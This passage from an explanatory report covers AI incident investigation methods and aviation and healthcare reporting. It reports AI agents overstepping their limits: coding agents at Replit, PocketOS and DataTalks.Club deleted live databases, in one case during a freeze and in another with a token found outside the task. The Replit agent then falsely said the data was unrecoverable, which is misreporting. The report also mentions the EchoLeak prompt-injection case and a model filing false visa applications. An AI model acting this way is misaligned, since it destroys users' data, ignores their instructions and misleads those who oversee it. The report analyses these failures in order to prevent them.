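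For the pharmacy, the top event might be "a customer takes a double dose". An AND gate below it joins two branches: the assistant recommends two tablets, and nothing corrects the advice before the customer takes them. Given the test results above, the first branch is itself an AND gate joining revision 41 and the model update. The second occurs only if the customer skips the leaflet and no pharmacist steps in.

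If the conditions are independent, their probabilities multiply at an AND gate. At an OR gate, the probability is one minus the chance that none of the conditions occurs. If two independent checks each fail 10% of the time, the chance that both fail is 1%, and the chance that at least one fails is 19%. In this example, an analyst who draws an AND gate when either failure would do harm will understate the probability of harm by a factor of 19.

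The failures in the pharmacy's case are probably not independent either. People who ask a chatbot about a dose are probably less likely than others to have read the leaflet, so multiplying average rates would understate the risk. The probabilities matter less after an incident than before one, though, and an investigator can get most of the tree's benefit by drawing it and checking which branches the evidence supports.

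### Layered defences

The psychologist James Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are active failures, such as a technician's slip, while others are latent failures that a designer or manager left in place long before the accident. An investigator using this model asks why each layer did not stop the harm.

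*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) describes two incidents that fit this model. In February 2026, a coding agent working for DataTalks.Club deleted a live database and its automated snapshots together. The company got its data back a day later from a snapshot that Amazon's support staff held internally. In April, an agent at PocketOS deleted the storage volume that held the company's live database and its backups. The hosting provider restored the data from its own backups. In both cases, the database and its backups appeared to be separate layers, but one action could destroy both, and the company recovered its data from a copy the agent could not reach.

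Investigators can easily misuse the Swiss cheese model by assuming that more layers always help. A second backup on the PocketOS volume would have added a layer, but the agent would have deleted it too. Investigators should therefore ask whether one fault, or one set of credentials, could defeat several layers at once.

### Systems methods

Sometimes every part works as its designers intended and the harm comes from how the parts fit together. The engineer Nancy Leveson developed an accident model, STAMP, for such cases. It treats safety as a matter of control: people and machines give instructions, receive feedback and act on what they believe is happening. Its investigation method, CAST, has roughly five steps, which the pharmacy could follow like this:

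1. Describe the loss and the rule that should have prevented it. The assistant must never recommend a dose that contradicts the leaflet.
2. Draw who controls what and what feedback they get. The digital team writes the instructions and watches the error rate, the chief pharmacist sets medical policy, and the provider updates the model.
3. For each of them, ask what they did, what they believed at the time and why it seemed reasonable. The digital team saw a service with no errors.
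4. Look for weaknesses in the whole arrangement. The pharmacists knew the right doses but never saw the answers, and the people who could see the answers had no medical training.
5. Recommend changes to the arrangement, such as a weekly sample of answers for a pharmacist to read.

*The Case of the Misnamed Cities* (Barroso, 2026) compared CAST with root cause analysis on a Google Maps incident in which the word "balance" appeared beside the names of some American cities. The incident involved a US Census dataset that had passed an evaluation. In Census tables, "balance" marks what remains of a merged city and county after statisticians count its smaller towns separately. If Maps copied the names, the data were correct and the software worked, but drivers saw a label meant for statisticians. A five-whys analysis of this incident could easily end with "bad data".

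*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies STPA, the version of Leveson's method used before a system has failed, to the most advanced AI models. It presents STPA as filling gaps left by root cause analysis and other traditional techniques.

CAST is laborious because it requires interviews with everyone who had some control, including suppliers, and a small company cannot do that for every wrong answer. Five whys is probably adequate for a minor fault with an obvious fix. A fault tree suits an incident with competing explanations, and CAST is worth the effort when the harm is serious or a previous fix has failed.

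### A framework for AI agents

None of these methods was designed for an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by using tools such as browsers and databases. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan adapted ideas from accident investigation for agents. They divide causes into system factors, which stay the same wherever the agent is used; contextual factors, which are specific to the task and setting; and cognitive errors, which are flaws in how the agent handled the task.

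| Group | Category | Examples of what can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training and feedback data | False, missing or poisoned data; human ratings that reward agreeable answers over correct ones |
| System | Learning methods | Training that reinforces the wrong goal, or makes the model memorise private data or forget something crucial |
| System | System prompt | Standing instructions that are too vague or encourage bad behaviour |
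| System | Scaffolding | Faults in the code that connects the model to users and tools, such as a filter that misses malicious input |
| Contextual | Task definition | Vague or conflicting instructions; too little time or money |
| Contextual | Tools | Excessive access; tools that are faulty, insecure or unavailable; errors the agent cannot see |
| Contextual | Information | Missing, outdated or false information; instructions planted by an attacker |
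| Cognitive | Observation | The agent overlooks relevant input or concentrates on irrelevant input |
| Cognitive | Understanding | It misreads what the input means or draws conclusions from too little |
| Cognitive | Decision-making | It pursues the wrong goal, forgets the goal or neglects better options |
| Cognitive | Action execution | It carries out a step incorrectly, fails to act or ignores an error message |

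System and contextual factors come earlier in the causal chain than cognitive errors, which are closest to the harm, so an investigator who concludes with "the agent misunderstood the request" has stopped too early. Ezell and colleagues use their cognitive categories to describe visible flaws in an agent's behaviour, without assuming that agents think as people do. The investigator uses these flaws to form hypotheses.

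The groups overlap. For example, a badly chosen reward signal can count as part of the system or part of the task, and Ezell and colleagues advise choosing whichever classification helps to find a remedy. This is sensible for one investigation, but two investigators could classify the same fault differently, so counts by category may not be comparable.

### The evidence each factor needs

Investigators need three kinds of evidence to test these hypotheses. Ezell and colleagues separate what belongs in the report from what the developer or deployer should keep in case an investigator asks for it.

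| Evidence | In the report | Kept for investigators | Mainly helps to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or parts that reveal nothing about users | Every input and output of the model and other components, including reasoning traces, with times and anonymised user and session identifiers | All three groups |
| System documentation and access | Links to public documentation, the exact model and system version, runtime settings | Training and evaluation details, a change log for each version, and secure access to the same version | System factors; access also allows reruns for all three groups |
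| Tool information | Each tool's name, version, powers and access requirements | Every call and reply, how the agent obtained access, errors, and the tool's state before, during and after | Contextual factors |

A reasoning trace is the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. Ezell and colleagues caution that it does not always match the process that produced the action, though it is the most tempting evidence to rely on because it reads like an explanation. Their detailed list also links users' prompts only to contextual factors, which seems too narrow because nobody can tell whether an agent misunderstood a request without reading it.

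EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how little an outsider can establish without this evidence. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could tell from public information that Copilot's filters had not stopped the attack. They could not determine whether Copilot failed to recognise the instructions as malicious or recognised them and complied anyway, and the two explanations suggest different repairs.

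Companies often delete logs before anyone needs them for an investigation. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after detecting a breach of its usage policies. Thirty days would be long enough for the pharmacy's incident, which staff noticed after 15 days, but not for the hiring system's fault, which went unnoticed for at least 106. Some business customers have agreements under which the developer stores nothing by default. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for an initial period, which would be longer for agents that handle purchases or financial decisions, and extending it when an incident needs investigation.

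Longer storage also creates risks. Sidhu and colleagues point out that attackers can sometimes identify people in data even after a company removes their names. They also want companies to preserve organisational records, including the risks that managers assumed and the safeguards they documented. Companies have little excuse for losing these files, which contain less personal data than chat logs and cost almost nothing to keep.

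On the first day of an incident, someone should suspend automatic deletion, copy the logs, prompts, settings and permissions list, and ask the provider to keep the model version available. The pharmacy needed the old version to fill in half of its test table.

### Confirmed, probable or unknown

Outsiders who analyse press reports have long had to label their guesses. Pittaras and McGregor, in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, infer technical causes for entries in the AI Incident Database, and each label carries a note of whether the cause is "known" or only "potential". Companies have better evidence but should do the same. No standard defines the terms, but these definitions would work:

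| Mark | What the author needs | Example from the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | Records that the condition existed, and either a test in which removing it removed the fault or a mechanism that leaves no alternative | Revision 41 and the model update together produced the wrong dose |
| Probable | Records that the condition existed, and a better fit with the evidence than any rival explanation | No pharmacist read sample answers before launch; one would probably have noticed |
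| Unknown | A note of what evidence is missing, who holds it and when the author expects it | Why the updated model dropped the words "once a day" |

The author should state separately how certain it is that a condition existed and how certain it is that the condition contributed to the failure. For example, it may be certain that no pharmacist read the sample answers but only probable that a reading would have caught the error. Later versions of the report should keep the causes that the investigation ruled out, with the reasons, so that the next investigator does not repeat the work.

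### A worked case: the Replit deletion

On Replit, people describe the software they want and an AI agent writes it. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was using it to build an app for SaaStr, his community for software entrepreneurs. After nine days, the agent deleted the live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles, according to SaaStr. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes and repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. The agent then told him that the data could not be recovered, but he got it back.

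Five whys might produce this chain:

1. Why did the live data disappear? The agent ran destructive commands on the database.
2. Why did it run them? By its own account, it panicked when its queries returned nothing.
3. Why could it do this during a freeze? The freeze was only an instruction in a chat, and the platform did not enforce it.
4. Why did the commands reach live data? The app used one database for both development and live customers.
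5. Why was there only one? Replit set up its apps that way, and SaaStr had not realised it.

The chain ends at a useful cause. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised to separate development databases from live ones automatically, which would have protected the data. But the third question doesn't follow from the second answer. The chain's author reached the database only because they already suspected it. An investigator who followed the chain strictly would have asked why the agent panicked, and soon reached the answer "the model predicted this output".

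The framework for agents gives a fuller account:

| Factor | What the public accounts support | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training, learning methods, system prompt | Nothing specific | Unknown |
| Scaffolding | The platform had no way to enforce a freeze, according to SaaStr | Probable root cause |
| Tools | The agent could change a database that held live data | Confirmed root cause |
| Information | The agent could not read Replit's documentation on restoring data | Probable cause of the false statement about recovery |
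| Task definition | Lemkin had no mode for discussing plans without letting the agent make changes | Probable contributing factor |
| Observation | Whether the freeze instruction was still in the agent's input | Unknown |
| Understanding | Whether the agent took the empty results as a sign of damage | Unknown |
| Decision-making | The agent acted without asking; the reason is unclear | Unknown |
| Action execution | No sign that the commands did anything other than what they specified | Unknown |

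Five whys missed the false statement about recovery because the statement came after the deletion and so was not one of its causes. The statement could have done more lasting harm than the deletion, since SaaStr writes that it nearly prevented the recovery. The evidence on its cause is fairly good. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* reports Masad saying that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", and on 1 August Palmer (2025), Replit's head of developer relations, announced that the agent now had access. Missing documentation explains why the agent did not know the answer, but not why it gave a confident wrong answer instead of saying that it did not know.

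Lemkin's trust in the agent also belongs in the account. He told Fortune (2025) that he "would have challenged" the agent's statement had he known what he later learned. The framework has no obvious place for a user's mistaken belief, and an investigator using CAST would probably have found that belief sooner.

The agent's claim that it "panicked" deserves very little weight. It made the claim when Lemkin questioned it, and a language model can produce a plausible explanation of its conduct whether or not the explanation is true. This agent had also just been wrong about whether the data still existed. Replit's logs could show the commands the agent ran, the results it received and the reasoning it wrote beforehand. TechSpot's *Vibe coding dream turns to nightmare as Replit deletes developer's database* reported that Replit would conduct a post-mortem.

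Public databases reduce root-cause analysis to a few labels. In the AI Incident Database, an automatic classification of *Incident 1152* gives the risk as "lack of capability or robustness" and the AI as the main cause. Neither label refers to the shared database involved in the incident. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) contains 487 records on AI agents and was set up partly because general databases do not consistently record credentials, tool access and delegated authority.

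The PocketOS incident shows that separate databases do not protect live data if an agent can get access to both. The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy meant for testing. When its credentials did not match, it found an access token with excessive permissions in an unrelated file and used it to delete the live data. The more general cause in both cases is that an agent could delete live data without anyone's approval. A report that listed only "shared database" as the cause would not have identified anything for PocketOS to fix.

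### Letting a model do the analysis

In a four-week course project in 2024, Mylius proposed that language models could read incident reports and infer likely causes. The project demonstrated fault-tree analysis of AI incidents and aimed to collect causes from many past reports. It was an early trial, and its inferences could be no more reliable than the reports, which mostly lack the evidence that Ezell and colleagues ask for.

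Models draft fault trees quickly, but the logic in their early drafts was seriously flawed. The University of York tested FLAGPT, a version of GPT customised for this task, and found that its logic was better than GPT-4's but still needed an expert's corrections. A person could do better but would take three to seven times as long. One risk was that the model would confuse AND and OR gates, an error that is hard to see in a tidy diagram. *Facilitating Fault Tree Analysis with Generative AI* (2026) therefore keeps the human analyst in charge and uses the model only to suggest further causes. This is probably the safest use, because an analyst can reject an unnecessary suggestion in a minute but may never notice a missing branch.

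*Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (Pinto, 2026) describes how Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, diagnosed eight database incidents in a live messaging system. Five of them depended on several processes acting at the same time. In all five, the agent announced a cause, released a fix and later withdrew its explanation. The agent already had everything it needed to diagnose the other three.

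Pinto attributes the failures mainly to the agent's lack of access to the running system, which was a problem in all five cases. In four of them, the agent also made reasoning errors, such as holding on to its first idea. Eight incidents in one system are a small sample, but the result suggests that better records would help more than a cleverer model. All five withdrawn explanations were fluent and fitted the logs, which is a reason not to mark a cause as confirmed on those grounds alone.

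### Stopping at a convenient cause

Healthcare adopted root cause analysis from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and many researchers think it has worked poorly there. *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) lists eight problems, starting with the name, which implies one cause or very few. It also describes how investigators stop at a "cause of mutual convenience", one that leaves out anything the organisation thinks it cannot change. They are encouraged to do this by deadlines and by usually working for the organisation where the harm occurred.

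Their main example is a cataract operation in which the surgical team implanted the wrong lens. The investigation found that two lenses had been in the room and that the double check had failed. The hospital responded with training, better documentation, a poster and a protocol that made the surgeon responsible for selecting the lens. A year later, another patient at the same hospital received a wrong lens that the surgeon had selected.

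AI failures are especially easy to attribute to a convenient cause. An investigator who writes "the model hallucinated" blames no employee, and the provider can call hallucination a known limitation of the technology. "Prompt error" also suits the provider, and any manager who did not write the prompt. Both explanations may be true but still omit whoever decided to let unchecked answers about medicines reach customers.

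Peerally and colleagues also describe the "problem of many hands". Suppliers contribute to accidents in hospitals, but investigations tend to assign responsibility to the hospital, which has no power to change the supplier's product. The pharmacy is in the same position with its model's provider, because it can rewrite its own instructions but can't change the model.

Defenders of root cause analysis accept much of this criticism. Patient Safety Solutions' *Trolling the RCA* (2017) replied to critics that the method "is not dead" and discussed its strengths and weaknesses. In *Root Cause?* (2019), Mira Solves, Carrillo and colleagues agree that many incidents have several causes and that remote causes matter as much as immediate ones, but still endorse looking for them. Peerally and colleagues themselves call the method promising and propose using professional investigators, giving patients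 and families a role, and analyzing many incidents together.

A 2025 review of investigations in community mental health, *The process and perspective of serious incident investigations*, found root cause analysis to be the dominant method in over 80% of the literature. Some of the work it covers praises the method as systematic and unthreatening to staff. Other work finds that it rarely identifies a root cause in mental health services and is unsuited to rare, complex events such as suicide. AI incidents include failures that investigators can test repeatedly, such as a wrong dose that appears in 31 of 50 tries, and events that they cannot, such as a single conversation that preceded a suicide. A report on such a conversation may never be able to honestly describe a cause as more than "probable".

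The replies answer the objection to the name well, since using the plural "causes" would mostly fix it. Their answer to the objection about convenience is weaker, because an investigator can list several causes and still leave out any that would embarrass someone. Analysing many incidents together would help, because a cause that each report leaves out may become obvious when twenty reports describe the same failure. *Dead Ends or Data Goldmines?* (2025) describes how the retailer Zalando has spent two years using language models to look for such patterns in its own post-incident reports. Zalando can do this because it has all the reports, but no AI company or regulator yet has all the reports of incidents across the AI industry.

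In a single report, the author can at least state where the analysis stopped and why, for example, "We did not investigate the approval of revision 41, because the person who approved it commissioned this report." That would be uncomfortable to write, but readers would learn more from it than from another paragraph about the model.

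## Near misses, confidentiality and blame in aviation reporting

In aviation, a state authority, rather than the airline, investigates accidents and publishes the findings, so the airline cannot decide where the analysis stops. Pilots, controllers and mechanics report smaller events through separate channels, which give them some protection from punishment.

### Accident investigations under Annex 13

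Annex 13 to the 1944 Chicago Convention sets the international rules for investigating accidents and serious incidents. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, maintains the annex. Its central rule, as quoted by the law firm DAC Beachcroft, makes prevention the sole objective of an investigation and adds that "it is not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability".

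The country where the accident happened normally investigates, through an authority independent of its aviation regulator. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and the operator's home country, may each appoint a representative. *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary by the airlines' trade body IATA and the pilots' federation IFALPA, gives the timetable. If an accident attracts heightened public attention, the authority should publish the established facts within 30 days. It later sends a draft of the final report to the other countries for comment and should append any comments it rejects. The final report should be public within 12 months if possible. Otherwise, the authority must publish a progress statement on every anniversary of the accident.

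The final report has four parts in a fixed order:

1. Factual information, such as the history of the flight, injuries, weather and flight recorders.
2. Analysis of the facts that bear on the causes.
3. Conclusions, meaning findings, causes and contributing factors, both immediate and systemic.
4. Safety recommendations, along with any safety measures already in place.

This order lets a reader accept the facts and still dispute the analysis. The analysis can also rule out causes. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its chairwoman presented the analysis to Congress (Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*). The first fifteen findings exclude causes such as tired pilots, faulty aircraft and bad weather.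 Two of them establish that the control tower had enough staff that night to give helicopters their own controller. The sixteenth is that one controller handled both helicopters and airliners, which added to his workload and impaired his performance. The two staffing findings have already shown that somebody chose this arrangement and was not forced into it by a staff shortage.

Countries often miss the publication deadline. The Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) counts 551 airliner accidents from 2020 to 2024. The magazine Airways quotes the Foundation as saying that final reports exist for only about 58% of airline accidents in those years, and for 41% of the fatal ones. Some governments have also ended investigations early or handed them to other bodies, according to ICAO. In March 2026, ICAO's council approved guidance suggesting that governments with a conflict of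 interest let another country investigate or invite observers. The amendment applies from November 2028.

### What happens to a voluntary report

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its way into Dulles Airport near Washington, killing everyone aboard. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

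The accident led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA has run since April 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, pays for it. The FAA did not want to collect the reports itself because it expected people to distrust a programme run by the body that punishes them, as AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how staff handle a report:

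1. **Receipt.** Staff stamp the report with the date. The reporter's name and address are on a separate strip at the top.
2. **Screening.** Two analysts, typically former pilots, controllers or mechanics, read it within five working days. If it describes a hazard, they can send an alert without names to an organisation able to fix it.
3. **Analysis.** They combine reports about the same event and choose which ones deserve closer study. They may telephone the reporter with questions.
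4. **Removal of names.** They return the strip to the reporter as proof of filing and delete everything that could identify anyone.
5. **Storage.** The coded record goes into a public database, and staff destroy the original.

ASRS is therefore confidential but not anonymous. Analysts need to know who the reporter is until they have asked their questions, and the reporter needs the strip to claim immunity.

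That immunity is narrow. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence if four conditions hold. The violation must have been inadvertent, and it must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years, and the pilot must have sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it. NASA does not keep reports of accidents and crimes confidential, and forwards them to the relevant agencies with the names attached.

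ASRS received about 400 reports a month at first and now generally receives more than 10,000, although it received only 8,846 in February 2026. Airline and air taxi pilots sent just over half of those. Since 1976, ASRS has received more than 2.3 million reports, which have led to more than 8,150 alerts, or roughly one for every 280 reports.

### Deadlines and just culture in the EU

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) requires much of this reporting. It covers any "occurrence", a safety-related event that endangers people or an aircraft, or could if not corrected, so it includes near misses. Pilots, controllers, engineers and ground staff must report occurrences that may pose a significant risk, and each organisation must also accept voluntary reports.

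| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Employee reports to the organisation | 72 hours after becoming aware |
| Organisation reports to the authority | 72 hours after becoming aware |
| Organisation sends preliminary analysis, if it finds a safety risk | 30 days after the employee's report |
| Organisation sends final analysis, where required | In principle, three months after the employee's report |

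If the employee and the organisation each use their full 72 hours, the authority receives the report within six days, compared with the EU AI Act's usual limit of 15 days.

The regulation defines just culture as a culture that does not punish people for actions "commensurate with their experience and training", but does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. Employers may not penalise staff for what a report contains, and authorities may not use a report against them in disciplinary or administrative proceedings. These protections cover the reporter and anyone else the report mentions. They do not apply to wilful misconduct, or to a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" that causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety. National criminal law can override part of the protection, and victims can still sue.

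The pharmacy chain's case shows where the protection might end. Somebody approved revision 41 without asking a pharmacist to read sample answers. If the chain had never required such a check, an employer following these rules would not punish that person and would start requiring one. If a pharmacist had warned that the assistant was doubling doses and the manager had published the revision anyway, the protection would probably not apply.

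Rules on just culture and confidentiality have been hard to put into practice. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2020) found that 11 member states had not designated a body to enforce the just-culture rules. Removing names also worked badly in small organisations, where colleagues could guess from the circumstances who was involved.

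### Do near misses share causes with accidents?

The case for collecting near misses depends on four premises: near misses share causes with accidents, they happen more often, people report them if protected, and the reports lead to changes.

The two flights into Dulles are good evidence of shared causes because the approach, the misunderstanding and the mountain were the same. The collision in Washington also followed years of close encounters between helicopters and airliners. But in both cases, investigators started with an accident and looked back for matching near misses. This method can't show how many accidents happened without a warning, or how many similar near misses were not followed by an accident.

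A near miss also includes whatever prevented the harm, which the accident lacked. Suppose a pharmacist catches 999 of every 1,000 wrong prescriptions. Studying the 999 near misses would reveal a lot about why doctors write wrong prescriptions, but very little about why the pharmacist missed the other one.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, cites research indicating that reducing near misses can also reduce harmful events. This seems most likely when the near misses and the harmful events involve the same procedure or defect. For example, a thousand reports of a chatbot giving the wrong opening hours would not help predict whether a model will assist with a weapon.

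### Are near misses more numerous?

Near misses are clearly more common than harmful events, though the ratio depends on the definition. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and less than 1% did major harm. Another estimate is that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events.

The NTSB counted 15,214 "close-proximity events" between helicopters and commercial aircraft near Reagan National from October 2021 to December 2024, according to FlightGlobal. That is about 13 a day, though a stricter definition of "close" would give a smaller number.

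Large numbers of reports help analysts find patterns, but some EU governments told the Commission that collecting and processing reports left them little time for analysis.

### Do people report if they are protected?

The growth of ASRS suggests that protecting reporters leads to more reports. In a survey of healthcare providers cited by Wei and Heim, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery, though survey answers are weak evidence of what people will do. In the EU, the number of reports stored each year rose from just over 200,000 in 2015 to 291,458 in 2019. But the EU regulation introduced new reporting duties and protections together, so their effects can't be separated in these figures.

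The best counterexample comes from the US railways, where the Federal Railroad Administration copied ASRS and also had NASA run the system. Only 23 of about 800 railroad companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Formal protection may also have little effect if managers dislike reports. At a hearing on the Washington collision, an NTSB staff member said that FAA air traffic staff feared retaliation and that managers "often discouraged filing reports because it made the facility look bad", the Washington Examiner reported.

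To report incidents, people seem to need both protection and a reason to think that somebody will use the report. Airline pilots also have a reason of their own to report, because doing so may save their licence.

### Do the reports lead to changes?

Reports sometimes lead to changes, which are easiest to trace when the hazard is small and physical. After an alert from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted "X" that was hard to identify in bad weather. After another alert, the FAA found that two of its charts disagreed about a holding pattern and arranged a correction. NASA also says ASRS had considerable input into the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activity in the cockpit during critical phases of flight. NASA is describing its own programme here, and it accepts that nobody can count the accidents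 that reports have prevented.

ASRS has no power to fix anything itself because the body that runs it is not a regulator. The Washington collision shows that a regulator can also fail to act on data it already has. The 15,214 events came from a voluntary reporting system that the FAA "could have used any time", Homendy said. According to the same NTSB staff member, the FAA mostly reviewed events one at a time to see whether anyone had broken a rule, so it missed the pattern. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* adds that the FAA did not act on recommendations from local controllers. The NTSB included both failures in the probable cause.

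The pilots who needed the warning in 1974 did not receive it. Fifty years later, the regulator had thousands of warnings and did not act on them, so this premise is the weakest of the four.

The EU evidence is more encouraging but inconclusive. After the regulation took effect, the accident rate fell from 3.5 to 1.3 per million flights. The Commission could not separate the effect of reporting from other factors that make flying safer, and concluded only that the regulation had "likely" made some contribution.

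### Why report counts cannot measure rates

The number of voluntary reports is the number of events multiplied by the share that people report, and usually nobody knows that share. Suppose 1,000 near misses occur in one year and people report 20% of them, which gives 200 reports. The next year there are 800 near misses, but people report 30%, which gives 240. Reports have risen by a fifth even though there were a fifth fewer near misses.

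The number of reports is a poor measure of safety, since both a rise and a fall can be good news. ASRS received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, but this 39% fall doesn't show that flying became safer, because the pandemic had grounded much of the fleet. When reports rose back above 100,000 in 2023, NASA called it a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. In 2025, reports to a programme for charter operators fell from 210 in January to 146 in June. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) suggested that this might reflect the season, safer flying or fewer people reporting.

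The 10-day rule also skews the data by encouraging pilots to report when they think they have broken a regulation, so hazards that break no rule are probably underrepresented. Several people may report the same event, and analysts choose which reports to code fully for the public database, so even a careful count of its records is a poor measure of how often something happens.

Researchers can estimate the share of events that get reported when several independent sources cover the same events. One study used FAA data from more than ten systems to estimate that 91% of wildlife strikes on commercial aircraft were reported, according to the longer version of Wei and Heim's paper. AI companies have an easier method because software can log every answer. After a colleague reports a wrong dose, the pharmacy could check a random sample of conversations to estimate how common such errors are.

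### Seven choices and nine industries

Wei and Heim reviewed US reporting systems in nine industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe each by seven design choices. The last two columns here apply their framework to ASRS and to the EU AI Act's rule for high-risk systems.

| Dimension | Options | ASRS | Article 73 |
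|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Learning | Both |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, third parties, employees, companies, governments | Mostly aviation staff, to NASA | Provider, to an authority |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety | Mainly safety and rights |
| Level of risk | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Anything short of an accident | Harm |
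| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential | Authority knows the provider |
| After the report | Sharing, disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Alerts and a public database | Investigation and possible regulatory action |

A hazard is a condition in the system, and a situation arises when that condition interacts with the outside world. In the visa case, the hazard was a test setup that had access to the live internet. The situation arose when the model started a form-filling task in that setup, and the near miss was the first false application.

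Wei and Heim found that few systems serve both learning and accountability, and they suggest that governments may need a separate system for each. Mandatory reporting generally covers severe harm, while voluntary systems can collect near misses and reports from people who are not legally required to report.

They also found that companies exploit vague thresholds. Some US states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their notification laws, and companies did not disclose these breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

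The study is more useful for designing a reporting system than for deciding whether to have one, because Wei and Heim chose industries with robust reporting regimes and did not weigh costs against benefits.

In 2024, CSET proposed combining three channels for reporting AI incidents. Organisations would have to report certain incidents, individuals and groups could report others voluntarily, and members of the public, journalists and watchdogs could file citizen reports. All three channels would follow the same minimum requirements. In the pharmacy example, the chain might file a mandatory report about the wrong doses if the harm were serious enough, the pharmacist might file a voluntary one, and the two drowsy customers might file citizen reports. If pharmacists at two other chains reported the same fault, an independent recipient could connect the three cases, which nobody could do for United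 and TWA in 1974.

CSET's combination of three channels makes sense, but it could also produce duplicate reports. Wei and Heim cite US cybersecurity as a warning, where 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap.

### Where AI differs from aviation

AI has few independent investigators. In aviation, ASRS analysts have more than 600 years of combined experience, by NASA's count, and the NTSB doesn't regulate airlines, so it has no regulatory decisions of its own to defend when it investigates. AI researchers have not yet agreed on methods of investigation, and many of the people who best understand the largest models work for the companies that build them. CSET's proposed investigation agency would have to hire some of them or train its own experts.

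Trade secrets are a harder problem, because removing names may not hide the source. Thousands of crews fly the same type of aircraft, so a report without names could come from any of them. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, and a detailed report about a model that filed visa applications might identify its developer to anyone in the industry. The details that would identify the company, such as the training data or the test setup, are often the ones other developers could learn from. Wei and Heim note that developers have been reluctant to share such information and that competition may discourage voluntary reporting. The EU's experience with small organisations suggests this problem would persist even if the recipient were trustworthy.

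Models also change quickly. An aircraft type can fly for decades, so a report that takes a year is still useful, but a company might have replaced an AI model by then. Lessons about how companies use models should therefore stay useful for longer than lessons about a particular model. For example, an alert soon after the Replit deletion could have been useful to PocketOS nine months later, even though the two agents ran on different platforms.

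People also disagree about what counts as an AI failure. A pilot who flies below the minimum altitude has clearly made an error, but users may disagree about whether a chatbot's answer was flattering or merely polite. If a reporting scheme accepts reports of anything someone dislikes, safety reports will be hard to find among the product complaints, a risk that Wei and Heim also raise.

AI incident reporting would also need different incentives. The FAA can offer pilots immunity because it can suspend their licences, but AI engineers are not licensed. They are more likely to fear dismissal or a lawsuit from their employer, so the EU's ban on retaliation by employers is a better model than the FAA's immunity. Companies would want different protection, such as a limit on the use of reports in court, which victims could reasonably oppose. Several FAA programmes also depend on labour unions,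 which barely exist in the AI industry.

A confidential scheme for AI near misses is still possible, but these considerations favour a narrow one. It could sensibly start with AI agents that act outside their permissions, because a written list of permissions gives reporters and analysts a standard to check against. Engineers and companies that use agents could report to a body with no power to fine them. That body should publish each alert with the developer's reply, or note that there was none, so that outsiders can see when a warning has gone unanswered.

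## How healthcare turns incident reports into changes

The confidential reporting scheme for aviation in the United States receives about 10,000 reports a month. England's National Health Service (NHS) records more than 25 times as many, so if filing reports were enough to make people safer, the effect should be visible in healthcare.

### How England records harm

Anyone, including NHS staff, can record incidents in a national service called Learn from Patient Safety Events, which fully replaced an older service in 2024. NHS England's *Policy guidance on recording patient safety events and levels of harm* defines an incident as something unexpected or unintended that "could have or did lead to patient harm", so near misses count. NHS England reviews the reports for new or under-recognised risks, according to its *Record a patient safety event*. It does not investigate individual incidents.

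The person who records an incident grades the physical harm on five levels. The counts below come from NHS England's *Patient Safety Event Data Quarterly Publication* (2026) and leave out incidents that seem to have involved no patient.

| Physical harm | Meaning, in brief | Incidents, January to March 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No physical harm | 473,479 | 64% |
| Low | Extra observation or minor treatment, and at most one further visit to a doctor or clinic | 223,409 | 30.2% |
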